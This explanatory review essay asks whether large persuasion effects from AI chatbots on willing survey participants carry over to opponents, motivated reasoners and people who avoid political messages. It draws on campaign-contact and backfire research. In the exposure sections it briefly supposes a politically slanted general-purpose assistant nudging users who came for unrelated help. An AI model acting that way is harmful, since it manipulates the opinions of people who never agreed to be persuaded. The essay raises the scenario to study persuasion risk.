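# Generalizing AI persuasion results from willing audiences to resistant ones

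## What the question is and how such effects are measured

In a typical persuasion experiment with an AI chatbot, a person rates how far they agree with a claim, discusses it for several minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue one side, and then rates the claim again. Participants nearly always come from survey panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. The changes in agreement are large by the standards of political communication. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that one conversation raised agreement with British policy positions by about 14 points on a 0–100 scale, of which about 2 points remained five to ten months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that earlier AI studies found effects on attitudes of 10 points or more.

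Election campaigns do much worse. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analyzed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Voters' inattention can't fully explain this result, because Kalla and Broockman calculated the effect on people who actually got the message where the data allowed, and in their own canvassing studies campaign workers spoke with voters face to face.

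The two sets of experiments differ in outcome, timing and scale. Campaign experiments measure how people choose between candidates with party labels weeks after a campaign contact, in percentage points of vote share. Chatbot experiments measure how people rate a policy minutes after the chat, in points on an agreement scale. The chatbot participants also agreed to take a survey and have a conversation, while voters find leaflets in the mailbox without having agreed to receive them. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot results predict anything about people who disagree strongly, are motivated to keep their view, or would never start the conversation. Researchers call this a question of external validity, which is whether a result holds for people, settings, messages or outcomes other than those studied. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political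 Outreach*, raise it about the AI persuasion literature generally, most of which measures attitude change in people whom researchers have assigned to the message.

### Three kinds of resistance

People can resist persuasion by disagreeing, wanting to keep their beliefs, or avoiding the message. These often occur together but don't have to, as a single policy can show. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that American state colleges charge residents.

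An opponent is someone who initially disagrees with the position a message argues for. One participant in that experiment was an opponent, and began by writing that the policy could strain resources meant for residents who had contributed to the community. A few messages later, the chatbot said that many of these students have no legal path to residency and asked whether the participant would like to hear why, and the participant said yes. This participant opposed the policy but did not avoid hearing arguments for it, and showed no obvious sign of having decided in advance not to change their mind.

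Suppose a student has no settled opinion on tuition, but her father campaigns against the policy and she would hate to disagree with him about it. She is happy to chat, but she looks for flaws in every figure that favors the policy and accepts without scrutiny any that counts against it. She is not an opponent, but she is engaging in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports what one wants to believe rather than by its quality. A nurse who mildly favors the policy and would weigh a new fact fairly might still delete every political message from an unknown sender. He is an avoider, someone who would not take part in the conversation or see the message if free to choose.

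The distinction between opponents, motivated reasoners and avoiders matters in practice because some are harder to detect than others. Researchers can identify opponents by asking one question before the conversation. Motivated reasoning is harder to detect because an honest skeptic and a motivated one may well type the same objection. Avoiders don't appear in the data unless researchers look for them.

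Avoidance is also a matter of degree and depends on the offer. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, asked people for the smallest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement, using a procedure that rewards truthful answers, and treated that amount as a measure of willingness. Someone who ignores a campaign's chatbot may talk to it for a dollar. Although it is convenient to speak of two groups, people are therefore "willing" or "avoiders" only relative to a particular offer.

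### Random assignment, uptake and attrition

To measure the effect of a conversation with a chatbot, researchers randomly assign participants either to argue with the chatbot or to join a comparison group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between their averages, beyond chance, comes from the conversation. The comparison group usually gets something to do as well. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a placebo conversation with an AI on an unrelated topic, and Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video.

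A placebo conversation is most useful when people can refuse to take part. Suppose a campaign offers a political chat to half of a town and compares the people who accept with everyone in the other half. It would be comparing people willing to chat with a group that includes people who would have refused. If the campaign offers the other half a chat about gardening, it can compare the people who accept in each half, provided the two offers look the same until people have accepted.

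Most chatbot studies avoid this problem through forced exposure, a design in which researchers assign participants to a message that they cannot easily skip. The exposure is not fully forced, though. In the British experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants could not, however, replace the political conversation with an activity they preferred.

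Outside a survey, the overall effect also depends on uptake, the share of people offered a message or conversation who engage with it. Uptake can be very low. When Chen and colleagues used Meta's platforms to advertise a paid chat with a bot, 8,253 users saw the ad, and 73 conversations (under 1% of that number) included at least two statements from the user.

When only some of the people a persuader tries to reach receive the message, its effect can be averaged in two ways. The effect among the treated is the average change in those who received the message. The intention-to-treat effect is the average change in everyone the persuader tried to reach, and it equals the effect among the treated multiplied by uptake, the share who received the message. If 5 people in 100 accept a chat and it moves them by 10 points, the effect among the treated is 10 points and the intention-to-treat effect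 is half a point.

That multiplication assumes that an offer has no effect on the people who turn it down, so it may overstate the average gain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gave 3,600 people in the US and UK descriptions of campaign outreach, and participants thought worse of the organization behind it when the contact came from an AI or when it openly aimed to persuade. The study measured reactions to a description, not opinions on an issue, so the size of any effect on refusers' opinions is unknown. If the invitation alone moved the 95 refusers 0.3 points away from the campaign's position, the average gain would be about 0.2 points instead of 0.5.

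Attrition, the loss of participants between the start of a study and its last measurement, means people can still avoid a persuader after being randomly assigned to one. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants completed the follow-up five weeks later. Losing a third of the sample makes estimates less precise. A worse problem arises if the two groups lose different kinds of people, for instance if those annoyed by the chatbot leave and those who like it stay. Hackenburg and colleagues lost only 3.5 to 5% of participants before the immediate measurement. Losses were uneven across conditions in two of their four studies, but the AI's lead over human persuaders remained in a calculation that assumed the least favorable pattern of dropout.

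### Two audiences and two forecasts

Take everybody a persuader might want to reach, and let *p* be the share who would talk to the chatbot if somebody offered it. The rest are avoiders. If researchers could somehow put the whole population through the conversation, then

average effect under forced exposure = *p* × (effect on the willing) + (1 − *p*) × (effect on avoiders)

This is an average over two groups, weighted by size, so it holds whatever the psychology is. If *p* is 5%, and the conversation moves willing people by 10 points and would move avoiders by 2, then forced exposure of everyone gives an average effect of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4 points. A voluntary offer gives 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, because the avoiders never have the conversation. The two results differ almost fivefold even though the chatbot and the population are the same.

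Most of what one would like to know about the first number depends on the avoiders. Here is the same calculation with *p* still at 5% and the effect on the willing still at 10 points:

| Effect on avoiders (points) | Forced exposure of everyone | Voluntary offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column doesn't change. A forecast for a chatbot that people choose to open, such as one on a campaign's website, depends on how many people open it and how it affects them, not on how it would have affected everyone else. Srinivasan makes the same point about advertising, where a campaign wants to know how well an ad works on the people likely to sit through it, but the standard test measures its effect on a random sample.

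Some AI persuasion reaches people who did not choose it. AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and takes part in political arguments online. A general-purpose assistant with a political slant would reach people who had opened it for help with a spreadsheet. Forecasts for these cases must also include the effect on avoiders, and when *p* is small they depend mostly on that effect. In the worked example, avoiders account for 1.9 of the 2.4 points. The effect must also be measured for the same kind of message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a static AI-written message, so the effect of a conversation can't be used as the estimate for a post in a feed, even for the same readers.

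A real panel study usually estimates neither of the quantities in the table. Its participants are not a cross-section of the public, and some of them would have ignored the same chatbot outside the study. If four in five panel members would accept the offer, the study would find an effect of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. That is correct for the panel but three and a half times the forced-exposure effect in the population. Researchers also cannot recover the two separate effects from the 8.4 without further information. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed one way to get it, which is to let some participants choose their own condition.

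### Opponents who agreed to take part

Researchers who worry about resistant audiences tend to look first at the participants in their own studies who initially opposed the position being discussed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of these opponents supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Chen and colleagues also found similar effects when they looked only at initial opponents.

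The 48% needs careful interpretation because a few of those people would have crossed the midpoint when asked again anyway, and someone who starts at 45 on a 0–100 scale needs only a small change to cross it. Still, the AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points over the humans is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement alone makes people immovable.

The result tells us much less about opponents in general, because the opponents in the study agreed to join. If a town has 1,000 opponents of the tuition policy and only 50 would take part in a study about it, recruiters can only draw on those 50. A larger sample estimates the average for people like those 50 more precisely but adds no information about the other 950. Researchers usually try to correct for this by weighting the sample to match the population on age, party and education. This works if willing and unwilling opponents who match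 on those traits would respond alike, which is the assumption in doubt.

Some evidence suggests that resistant people would not respond the way willing ones do. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts of chats with panel members and chats with people who had come through Meta ads, and concluded that their survey participants were more persuadable or readier to engage than the typical American. Hackenburg and colleagues found the AI's advantage over humans in 45 of 49 subgroups, but warn that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. Higher pay does not bring in everyone who is reluctant. Srinivasan's study of aversion had to leave out anyone whose price exceeded the wage on offer, so the most averse people were missing from the 823 of 883 respondents who went on to the experiment.

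The true effect on avoiders is not necessarily smaller. In *Persuading the Enemy*, de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues assigned people to read partisan news, and the views of those who would have chosen entertainment instead shifted most.

### Receiving and accepting

A model from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* offers a reason why avoiders might be either easier or harder to persuade. In the model, a person must encounter and understand a message ("receive" it) before accepting or rejecting it. Politically engaged people receive more messages, but they are also better at resisting them, because people resist an uncongenial argument only to the extent that they know enough to notice that it conflicts with their outlook (the "resistance axiom" in the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*).

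Hypothetically, a barely interested voter might have a 10% chance of receiving a message and a 60% chance of accepting it once received. For a moderately interested voter the chances might be 50% and 30%, and for a devoted partisan 90% and 5%. Multiplying the two gives persuasion chances of 6%, 15% and 4.5%, so the moderately interested voter is the easiest to persuade in ordinary life. Forced exposure pushes the chance of reception toward 100% for all three, and their chances of persuasion approach 60%, 30% and 5%. The barely interested voter is then the easiest to persuade, so the experiment ranks the voters in a different order from the one a campaign would find.

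On this account, some avoiders stay away out of indifference and might be easy to persuade if anyone reached them. Others stay away because they expect the message and don't want to hear it, and they would also resist at the second step, acceptance. The average effect on avoiders depends on the proportion of each group, which presumably varies by issue. Opponents and motivated reasoners, by contrast, resist mostly at the acceptance step. Chen and colleagues, who apply the model to AI, point out that existing chatbot research has concentrated on that step.

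The third part of the model concerns how people answer survey questions. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, they average over whatever considerations are on their mind at that moment. A rating given a minute after a conversation will therefore draw on what the chatbot has just argued, which is one reason follow-up surveys matter. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), written two decades after the book, judges the core of the model sound but says the book overrated the importance of the opinions it explains. Party supporters may repeat their leaders' line in a survey without giving it much weight when they vote, while other views (Zaller's examples include racism and hatred of taxes) are hard for leaders to shape. A chatbot that changes survey answers that repeat a party line may have little effect on these more resistant views.

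### Why estimates of AI risk depend on the answer

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of winning a supporter with a chatbot. Through Prolific, a large survey panel, they could buy a conversation between a voter and a chatbot for about $2.39. Assuming a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, that comes to $48 per additional supporter, compared with their estimate of $100 for ordinary campaign video ads. The calculation assumes that the effect on ordinary voters would be the same as on panel members, and they acknowledge that this may make the chatbot look more cost-effective than it is. If the effect on ordinary voters were 2 points, each additional supporter would cost about $120, more than with video ads.

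For AI that people don't seek out, the error could be in the opposite direction. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the reach of digital content varies by factors of tens or hundreds, while its persuasiveness per person varies much less. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves 100,000 willing visitors by 10 points each, and a slanted assistant moves 100 million users by half a point each. The assistant's total effect on opinion is fifty times as large. Whether half a point is a reasonable guess, or should be zero, depends largely on how people who would never have signed up for a persuasion experiment respond.

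## Survey experiments that show partisans evidence against their side

Survey experiments can show whether people reject unwelcome evidence once they have seen it. Researchers give people evidence against their own side and measure whether their opinions move toward it, stay the same or move away. The participants are opponents who agreed to take part, unlike people who avoid opposing arguments altogether. But anyone who manages to reach those avoiders will still need to know whether people can dislike an argument and shift toward it anyway.

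### Motivated reasoning and the backfire effect

The pessimistic answer draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 essay *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. In the version political scientists use, people reason with both an accuracy goal, which pushes them toward the correct answer, and a directional goal, which pushes them toward the answer they would like (Coppock 2019, a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*).

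Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the theory into political science in 2006 with two studies of undergraduates, each covering both gun control and affirmative action. In the gun control version of one study, students rated four arguments on each side. They rated their own side's arguments higher, spent longer reading the other side's, and put more effort into criticizing those than into supporting their own. In the other study, students chose what to read from four sources, including the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns, and tended to pick sources they agreed with. Taber and Lodge also reported that students' views became more extreme, which they took as evidence that balanced information polarizes people.

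Coppock accepts everything except that last claim. The students had chosen what to read, so a gun control supporter who mostly read arguments for gun control may have found them convincing. If so, the students' views became more extreme because they avoided the other side's arguments, not because they read and rejected them.

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction can strengthen the false belief it is supposed to remove, which they called a backfire effect. According to Pocket's *LOL Something Matters*, they gave 130 students a mock news report about a speech that described Iraq as a place where terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction. Half the students then read that the CIA had found no evidence of such weapons. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than those who did not. If people usually responded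 this way, arguing with opponents would be worse than leaving them alone.

### Looking for more cases of backfire

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) wanted to find which other issues produce a backfire effect. They told Poynter (2016) that they had expected corrections to backfire among liberals on some issues and among conservatives on others. Participants read claims by politicians, and some also read a correction. One claim was Hillary Clinton's reference to an "epidemic of gun violence", although gun violence had fallen by half over the previous 20 years.

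Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and found no correction that reliably backfired. An earlier version of the paper, with 36 issues, had reported one backfire, again on Iraq's weapons, but it disappeared when they worded the question more simply. Liberals moved significantly toward the correction on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

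Partisanship still made a difference. Wood told Poynter that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. People who had read the corrections also knew more but wanted the same policies as people who hadn't. This limits what the result implies for political persuasion, which usually aims to change what people want.

Not every report of backfire has been overturned. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, cite work by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting a misperception about vaccines made vaccine-averse people less inclined to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler found the same in a second study.

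### Opposed groups that move the same way

Guess and Coppock tested arguments about policy instead of corrections of fact, in three experiments. In the first, 2,122 Americans saw either graphs on gun laws and gun deaths or no graphs, less than three weeks after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. In the second, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. The third reworked a 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same mixed evidence to students on both sides of the death penalty debate. Each side reported becoming more extreme, but because all the students saw the same evidence, the study couldn't show how they would have responded to different evidence. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people to different pairs of invented research reports, some of which indicated that capital punishment reduces crime and others that it increases it.

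The table gives their estimates for one outcome from each experiment. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Message | Outcome | Change among people who already agreed | Change among people who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs favoring stricter gun laws | Share who support stricter laws | +1 percentage point† | +2 points† |
| Graphs against stricter gun laws | Same | −3 points† | −7 points |
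| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Preferred hourly minimum | +$1.40 | +$0.60† |
| Two videos against a higher minimum wage | Same | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Each report that capital punishment reduces crime | Belief that it does, 1–7 scale | +0.12† | +0.31 |
| Each report that capital punishment increases crime | Same | −0.20 | −0.36 |

Across all the outcomes they measured, Guess and Coppock found that 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the message, though only 11 were statistically significant. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects several participant counts and estimates but leaves the conclusion unchanged.

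In five of the six rows, the people who disagreed moved further than the people who agreed. This may well come partly from the limits of the scales, since someone who is already sure that executions deter crime can't become much surer. The comparison also depends on the question. The videos for a higher minimum wage raised opponents' preferred wage by less than half as much as supporters', but on a 1–7 scale of support for an increase, opponents moved about twice as far (0.77 against 0.35). The experiments are therefore better evidence that both sides move in the same direction than that they move by the same amount.

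They also show the pattern Wood and Porter found, in which evidence changes beliefs about facts more than support for policies. Among people who opposed the death penalty, each report that it reduces crime raised belief in deterrence by 0.31 points. Each report raised support for the penalty by only 0.07 points, an increase that could easily be chance.

The average effect of a message can be positive even if some people move away from it. If 90 people in 100 move 2 points toward the message and the other 10 move 3 points away, the average is still +1.5. Guess and Coppock looked for signs of this by checking whether the messages spread opinions further apart. They found no reliable increase in spread on gun control or capital punishment, but they found some on the minimum wage. That increase could mean backlash, or that everyone moved toward the message by different amounts.

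Coppock went on to claim that, in general, opposed groups respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. He calls this persuasion in parallel because plotting each group's average opinion with and without the message gives two parallel lines. His 2021 draft covers 23 survey experiments. In one, people read an op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart on a seven-point scale, and both moved half a point to a point toward Paul's position. Typical effects are smaller, around 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

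On this account, people can be persuaded by arguments they dislike. The students in Taber and Lodge's study rated opposing arguments poorly, but a poor rating doesn't show that the argument had no effect.

### When a party leader disagrees

Coppock's claim excludes group cues, which are signals about who supports a policy. In ordinary politics, arguments and cues tend to arrive together. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested them together, using 48 messages with arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. The researchers told some participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position to the message.

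A message worked about as well on people who had just learned that their leader disagreed with it, although it should have worked less well if loyalty makes people discount inconvenient arguments. The leader's position did change attitudes, as Rand said in an announcement from MIT Sloan (2023), but its effect was separate from the message's. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two pieces of evidence and combining them. Brailey and Kelly reproduced the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under additional checks.

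However, participants learned only what the leader thought. Partisan media would normally also supply justifications and talking points, which might give people reasons to dismiss the opposing argument.

Partisan cues can produce backlash when they are the message. In the COVID-19 messaging experiments in *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and endorsements by Trump pushed people in different directions. Nonpartisan information and expert guidance often helped and rarely polarized people. Strong attachment to a leader may also limit what arguments can do. *Elite rhetoric about Trump's prosecution had limited impact*, a PsyPost article, describes research in which a prosecutor's message slightly increased opposition to political retaliation among people who leaned Republican, but not among strong Republicans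 or Trump loyalists.

### Political ads in 2016

Choosing a candidate is a harder test, because party loyalty directly affects it. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 campaign ads in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they took a sample from the survey firm YouGov's panel and randomly assigned people to watch current campaign ads or a car insurance ad.

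On average, an ad moved ratings of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect on candidate ratings was 0.035 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a standard error of the same size, so chance could easily account for the difference.

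That comparison pools ads from both sides, and the results are less uniform when the ads are separated by party. Republicans moved 0.05 points in response to pro-Republican ads and 0.04 in response to pro-Democratic ones, though neither estimate is statistically significant. Democrats moved 0.11 points in response to pro-Democratic ads and −0.03 in response to pro-Republican ones, so they seem to have responded only to their own side's ads. Coppock and colleagues call this partial support for the idea that messages work better on people who share the sender's party.

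It is also unclear how far such small effects can guide expectations about AI conversations. When the average effect is 0.05 points on a five-point scale, one group can respond half as strongly as another and the two will still look almost identical. If a conversation moved one group by 14 points out of 100 and another by half as much, the 7-point difference would be substantial.

Recent studies of written messages have had mixed results on whether responses differ by party. In exploratory analyses, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) reports that AI-written messages moved the strongest Democrats about 5 points more than the strongest Republicans. People also moved further toward a policy the more they already supported it, contrary to the pattern in most of Guess and Coppock's comparisons. The party difference was similar for human-written messages, at about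 4 points, so AI authorship probably doesn't explain it. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* (2026) reports no significant difference by party in responses to messages about health and justice, but with 421 Republicans and 944 Democrats spread across its conditions, the study could have missed a modest one.

### Why parallel movement does not refute motivated reasoning

Coppock treats backlash as a central prediction of motivated reasoning and its absence as a problem for the theory. Several political scientists who discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) doubted that the theory predicts backlash. Andrew Little, who builds mathematical models of motivated reasoning, expects such reasoning to weaken the effect of information more often than reverse it. James Druckman pointed out that the experiments neither measured nor manipulated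 people's motives.

Suppose an argument would move an impartial reader by 10 points. Opponents move by only 4 because they want to keep their view, and supporters also move by 4 because they have little room left on the scale. A plot of the two groups would show parallel lines, even though the opponents had discounted more than half of the argument. A researcher could detect this only by knowing that the impartial response was 10, and there is no agreed standard for how much an argument ought to change a policy opinion. The same problem applies to claims that AI dialogues contradict motivated reasoning.

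The opposite mistake is just as easy, because people can look biased without having any motive to protect their beliefs. Coppock shows this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Imagine a climate skeptic who thinks that 5% of studies are high quality. She believes that a high-quality study has a 1% chance of concluding that climate change is real, and that a low-quality study has a 95% chance. When a study does reach that conclusion, the probability she should assign to its being high quality is

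(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,800. Had the study concluded that climate change is a hoax, the same formula would give 51%. She would judge the study by its conclusion, as a motivated reasoner would, but she would be doing so because of what she already believed. Since prior beliefs and motives usually point the same way, the poor ratings that Taber and Lodge's students gave to opposing arguments fit either explanation. Kunda conceded in 1990 that critics could reinterpret all the research on motivated reasoning in this way.

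Parallel movement also leaves the gap between the parties unchanged. If an argument raises support for a policy from 20% to 25% among Republicans and from 80% to 85% among Democrats, the parties are still 60 points apart. The political scientist Larry Bartels argued in 2002 that a persistent gap is a sign of bias, since people who interpret the same evidence in the same way should eventually agree. John Bullock replied in 2009 that they have to agree only if the thing they are judging stays the same. Druckman's point about values is perhaps more important for policy. Two people can agree on whether executions deter crime and still disagree about whether the state should carry them out.

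Outside experiments, Democrats and Republicans do not always change their views in parallel. Support for same-sex marriage rose in both parties between 2001 and 2017, but on abortion the parties have moved apart since the 1970s and 1980s, when their average views were almost identical. John Sides, another critic, saw such cases as a reason to be less optimistic about experiments that make people consume information. Little saw no contradiction, because partisans may diverge when they see different information. People may also have changed parties to match their views on abortion. If Little is right, an experiment that shows everybody the same message removes one of the main causes of polarization.

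### Online panels and national samples

Two of Guess and Coppock's three experiments used Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its workers are on average younger, better educated and more liberal than other Americans. These differences distort an estimate of a message's average effect only if people who differ in these ways also respond differently to the message. Suppose young people make up 70% of a panel and 40% of the population. If a message moves everyone by 5 points, the average effect is 5 points in both groups. If it moves young people by 8 points and older people by 2, the average effect is 6.2 points in the panel and 4.4 in the population.

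Comparisons of convenience and national samples have mostly found similar effects. Guess and Coppock cite earlier work in which estimates from Mechanical Turk closely matched those from national samples, and a 2018 study by Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix attributed the match partly to effects varying little between kinds of people. The flat-tax op-ed had similar effects on Mechanical Turk workers and on a separate sample of policy professionals, including journalists, lawyers and Washington staffers. Coppock (2016) reports 20 experiments, on both convenience and national samples, in which people's opinions shifted in the direction the information supported, whatever their background or starting opinion.

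In Guess and Coppock's gun control experiment, which used a national sample, opinions moved less than in their Mechanical Turk samples. But the sample may not be the reason, because the issue was also different and the country was in the middle of a fierce debate about gun control.

A probability sample improves on a volunteer panel because researchers choose whom to invite at random from nearly the whole population, but people can still decline. Of the 1,500 people whom Guess and Coppock invited back after an earlier survey for the minimum wage experiment, 331 did not take part. In the advertising experiments, 42% of those who started a survey did not finish it. Coppock and colleagues found no sign that the ads drove people away, and they weighted the remaining sample to resemble the population, though those who left may still have differed from those who stayed. When a panel and a national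 sample give the same result, both results come from people who agreed to take part. Guess and Coppock name selective avoidance as one reason their findings might not hold outside an experiment.

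## Campaign contact in US general elections

Campaigns send mail, place calls and knock on doors without waiting for voters to ask. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 experiments on this kind of contact, added nine studies of their own, and estimated that its persuasive effect was zero. But the voters in their canvassing experiments were willing in some respects, since they had completed one survey, opened the door to a stranger and then completed another survey. The gap between this estimate and the large effects found for chatbots therefore can't be read simply as the difference between a resistant audience and a willing one.

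### From the voter file to the follow-up survey

All nine new studies followed canvassers from Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labor federation that usually supports Democrats. Working America paid for and ran the canvassing, and Kalla and Broockman advised it without pay and analyzed the results. Seven of the studies were randomized experiments, which took roughly the same course:

1. Working America picks out registered voters whom it believes to be persuadable.
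2. A polling division invites them by letter to a paid online survey, which covers many political and social topics and doesn't mention Working America.
3. Working America randomly assigns the people who complete the survey to a persuasive visit or a placebo visit.
4. Canvassers open every visit in the same way and move to the assigned script only once the right person has answered. In a persuasive visit, they ask which issue matters most to the voter and whom the voter supports, then argue for the endorsed candidate on that issue. In a placebo visit, they might ask where the voter gets the news.
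5. Several days later, the pollsters survey everyone who came to the door in either group.

The identical opening keeps the two groups comparable. In an Ohio experiment that began in August 2016, canvassers had persuasive conversations with 378 voters and placebo conversations with 383. On election day, 55% of the persuasion group and 57% of the placebo group answered a survey. Kalla and Broockman combined each voter's answers about a race into one score and converted the difference between the groups into approximate percentage points of vote share.

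Without a placebo, researchers estimate the effect on the voters reached by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share reached, which also magnifies the error. In a Pennsylvania study by Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny, support for the endorsed candidates was 6 points lower among everyone assigned to canvassing. Kalla and Broockman assumed that canvassers had reached a fifth of these voters and divided by 0.2, which gave an effect of −30 points among the people reached. The interval ran from −60 to slightly above zero, so wide that the estimate is almost no help in judging whether canvassing works.

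### The pooled estimates

The table shows Kalla and Broockman's results from combining the experiments that came before their own. Voters choose a party's candidate in a primary and vote directly on a proposed law in a ballot measure, so they can't just pick their party's side from the ballot in either case. The 95% confidence intervals show roughly which true effects are plausible given the data.

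| Contest and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, immediate survey | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, later survey | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row amounts to about one voter persuaded in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. But about 70% of the weight in that row comes from a single mail experiment in a congressional race, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.50, because the averages give more weight to more precise experiments. The other estimates average roughly 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. That average is still small, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is close to zero.

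Face-to-face contact was the biggest gap in the earlier research. The average effect in eight studies of visits and calls close to an election was −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. After adding their own studies, Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect of personal contact in the last two months at 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66). They estimated the effect of mail, ads and other impersonal contact at 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83).

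The contrast with ballot measures is better supported than the contrast with primaries. Kalla and Broockman describe both effects as clearly significant, but the interval for primaries includes zero. Their best example of a primary is the 2015 Democratic contest for mayor of Philadelphia, where a survey a week after Working America's visits found that they had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. This result needs some caution because 52% of the voters who heard the persuasive script answered the survey, compared with only 40% of the placebo group. The respondents in the two groups were similar in age, sex, race and earlier opinion of the candidate, which makes a serious distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

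### Early effects and their decay

Kalla and Broockman think campaigns can persuade in two circumstances, one of which is contact several months before a general election. The pooled estimate of 2.13 points is weak evidence for this on its own. It rises to 3.16 points (1.34 to 4.99) without one study that tested seven kinds of advertising and mail, but excluding an unfavorable study after seeing its results makes the higher estimate less convincing.

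Four campaigns provide better evidence, because researchers could compare different timings within the same contest. The figures are again in percentage points, and only those in the first results column are statistically significant.

| Campaign | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, late survey | Late contact, late survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
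| Rick Perry for governor, TV ads | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate 2016, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature 2015, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

Kalla and Broockman argue that an early message raises considerations voters haven't yet heard elsewhere, but as the election approaches, the media supply arguments from all sides and voters return to their party. Ordinary forgetting could explain part of the pattern just as well. The effect of the Perry ads disappeared within a week, many months before the election.

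Late contact failed to persuade even when the survey followed within days, so forgetting can't explain the failure. The late estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of late mail could easily be as large as that of early mail. In Ohio, however, the difference between the early and late canvassing effects is statistically significant.

An AI experiment run well before an election should be compared with the early surveys in this table, so an immediate effect of several points would not contradict Kalla and Broockman's findings. To show that a chatbot persuades voters better than a canvasser does, researchers would need to survey the same people again close to election day, or run the conversations then.

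### Working America's search for persuadable voters

The other circumstance arises when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign works unusually hard to find the voters who would mind. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group. The group surveyed voters and wrote to those who shared its view, telling them that the Republican incumbent did not consistently support abortion rights. Many had not known this. The letters moved recipients' votes by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6), one of the few significant effects near a general election.

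Working America used an experiment to choose which voters to target. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move toward his Democratic opponent, while white voters appeared to move away. Working America removed many white voters from its list, and a later survey found the same split. The survey experiments on policy arguments rarely found backlash like that among these white voters.

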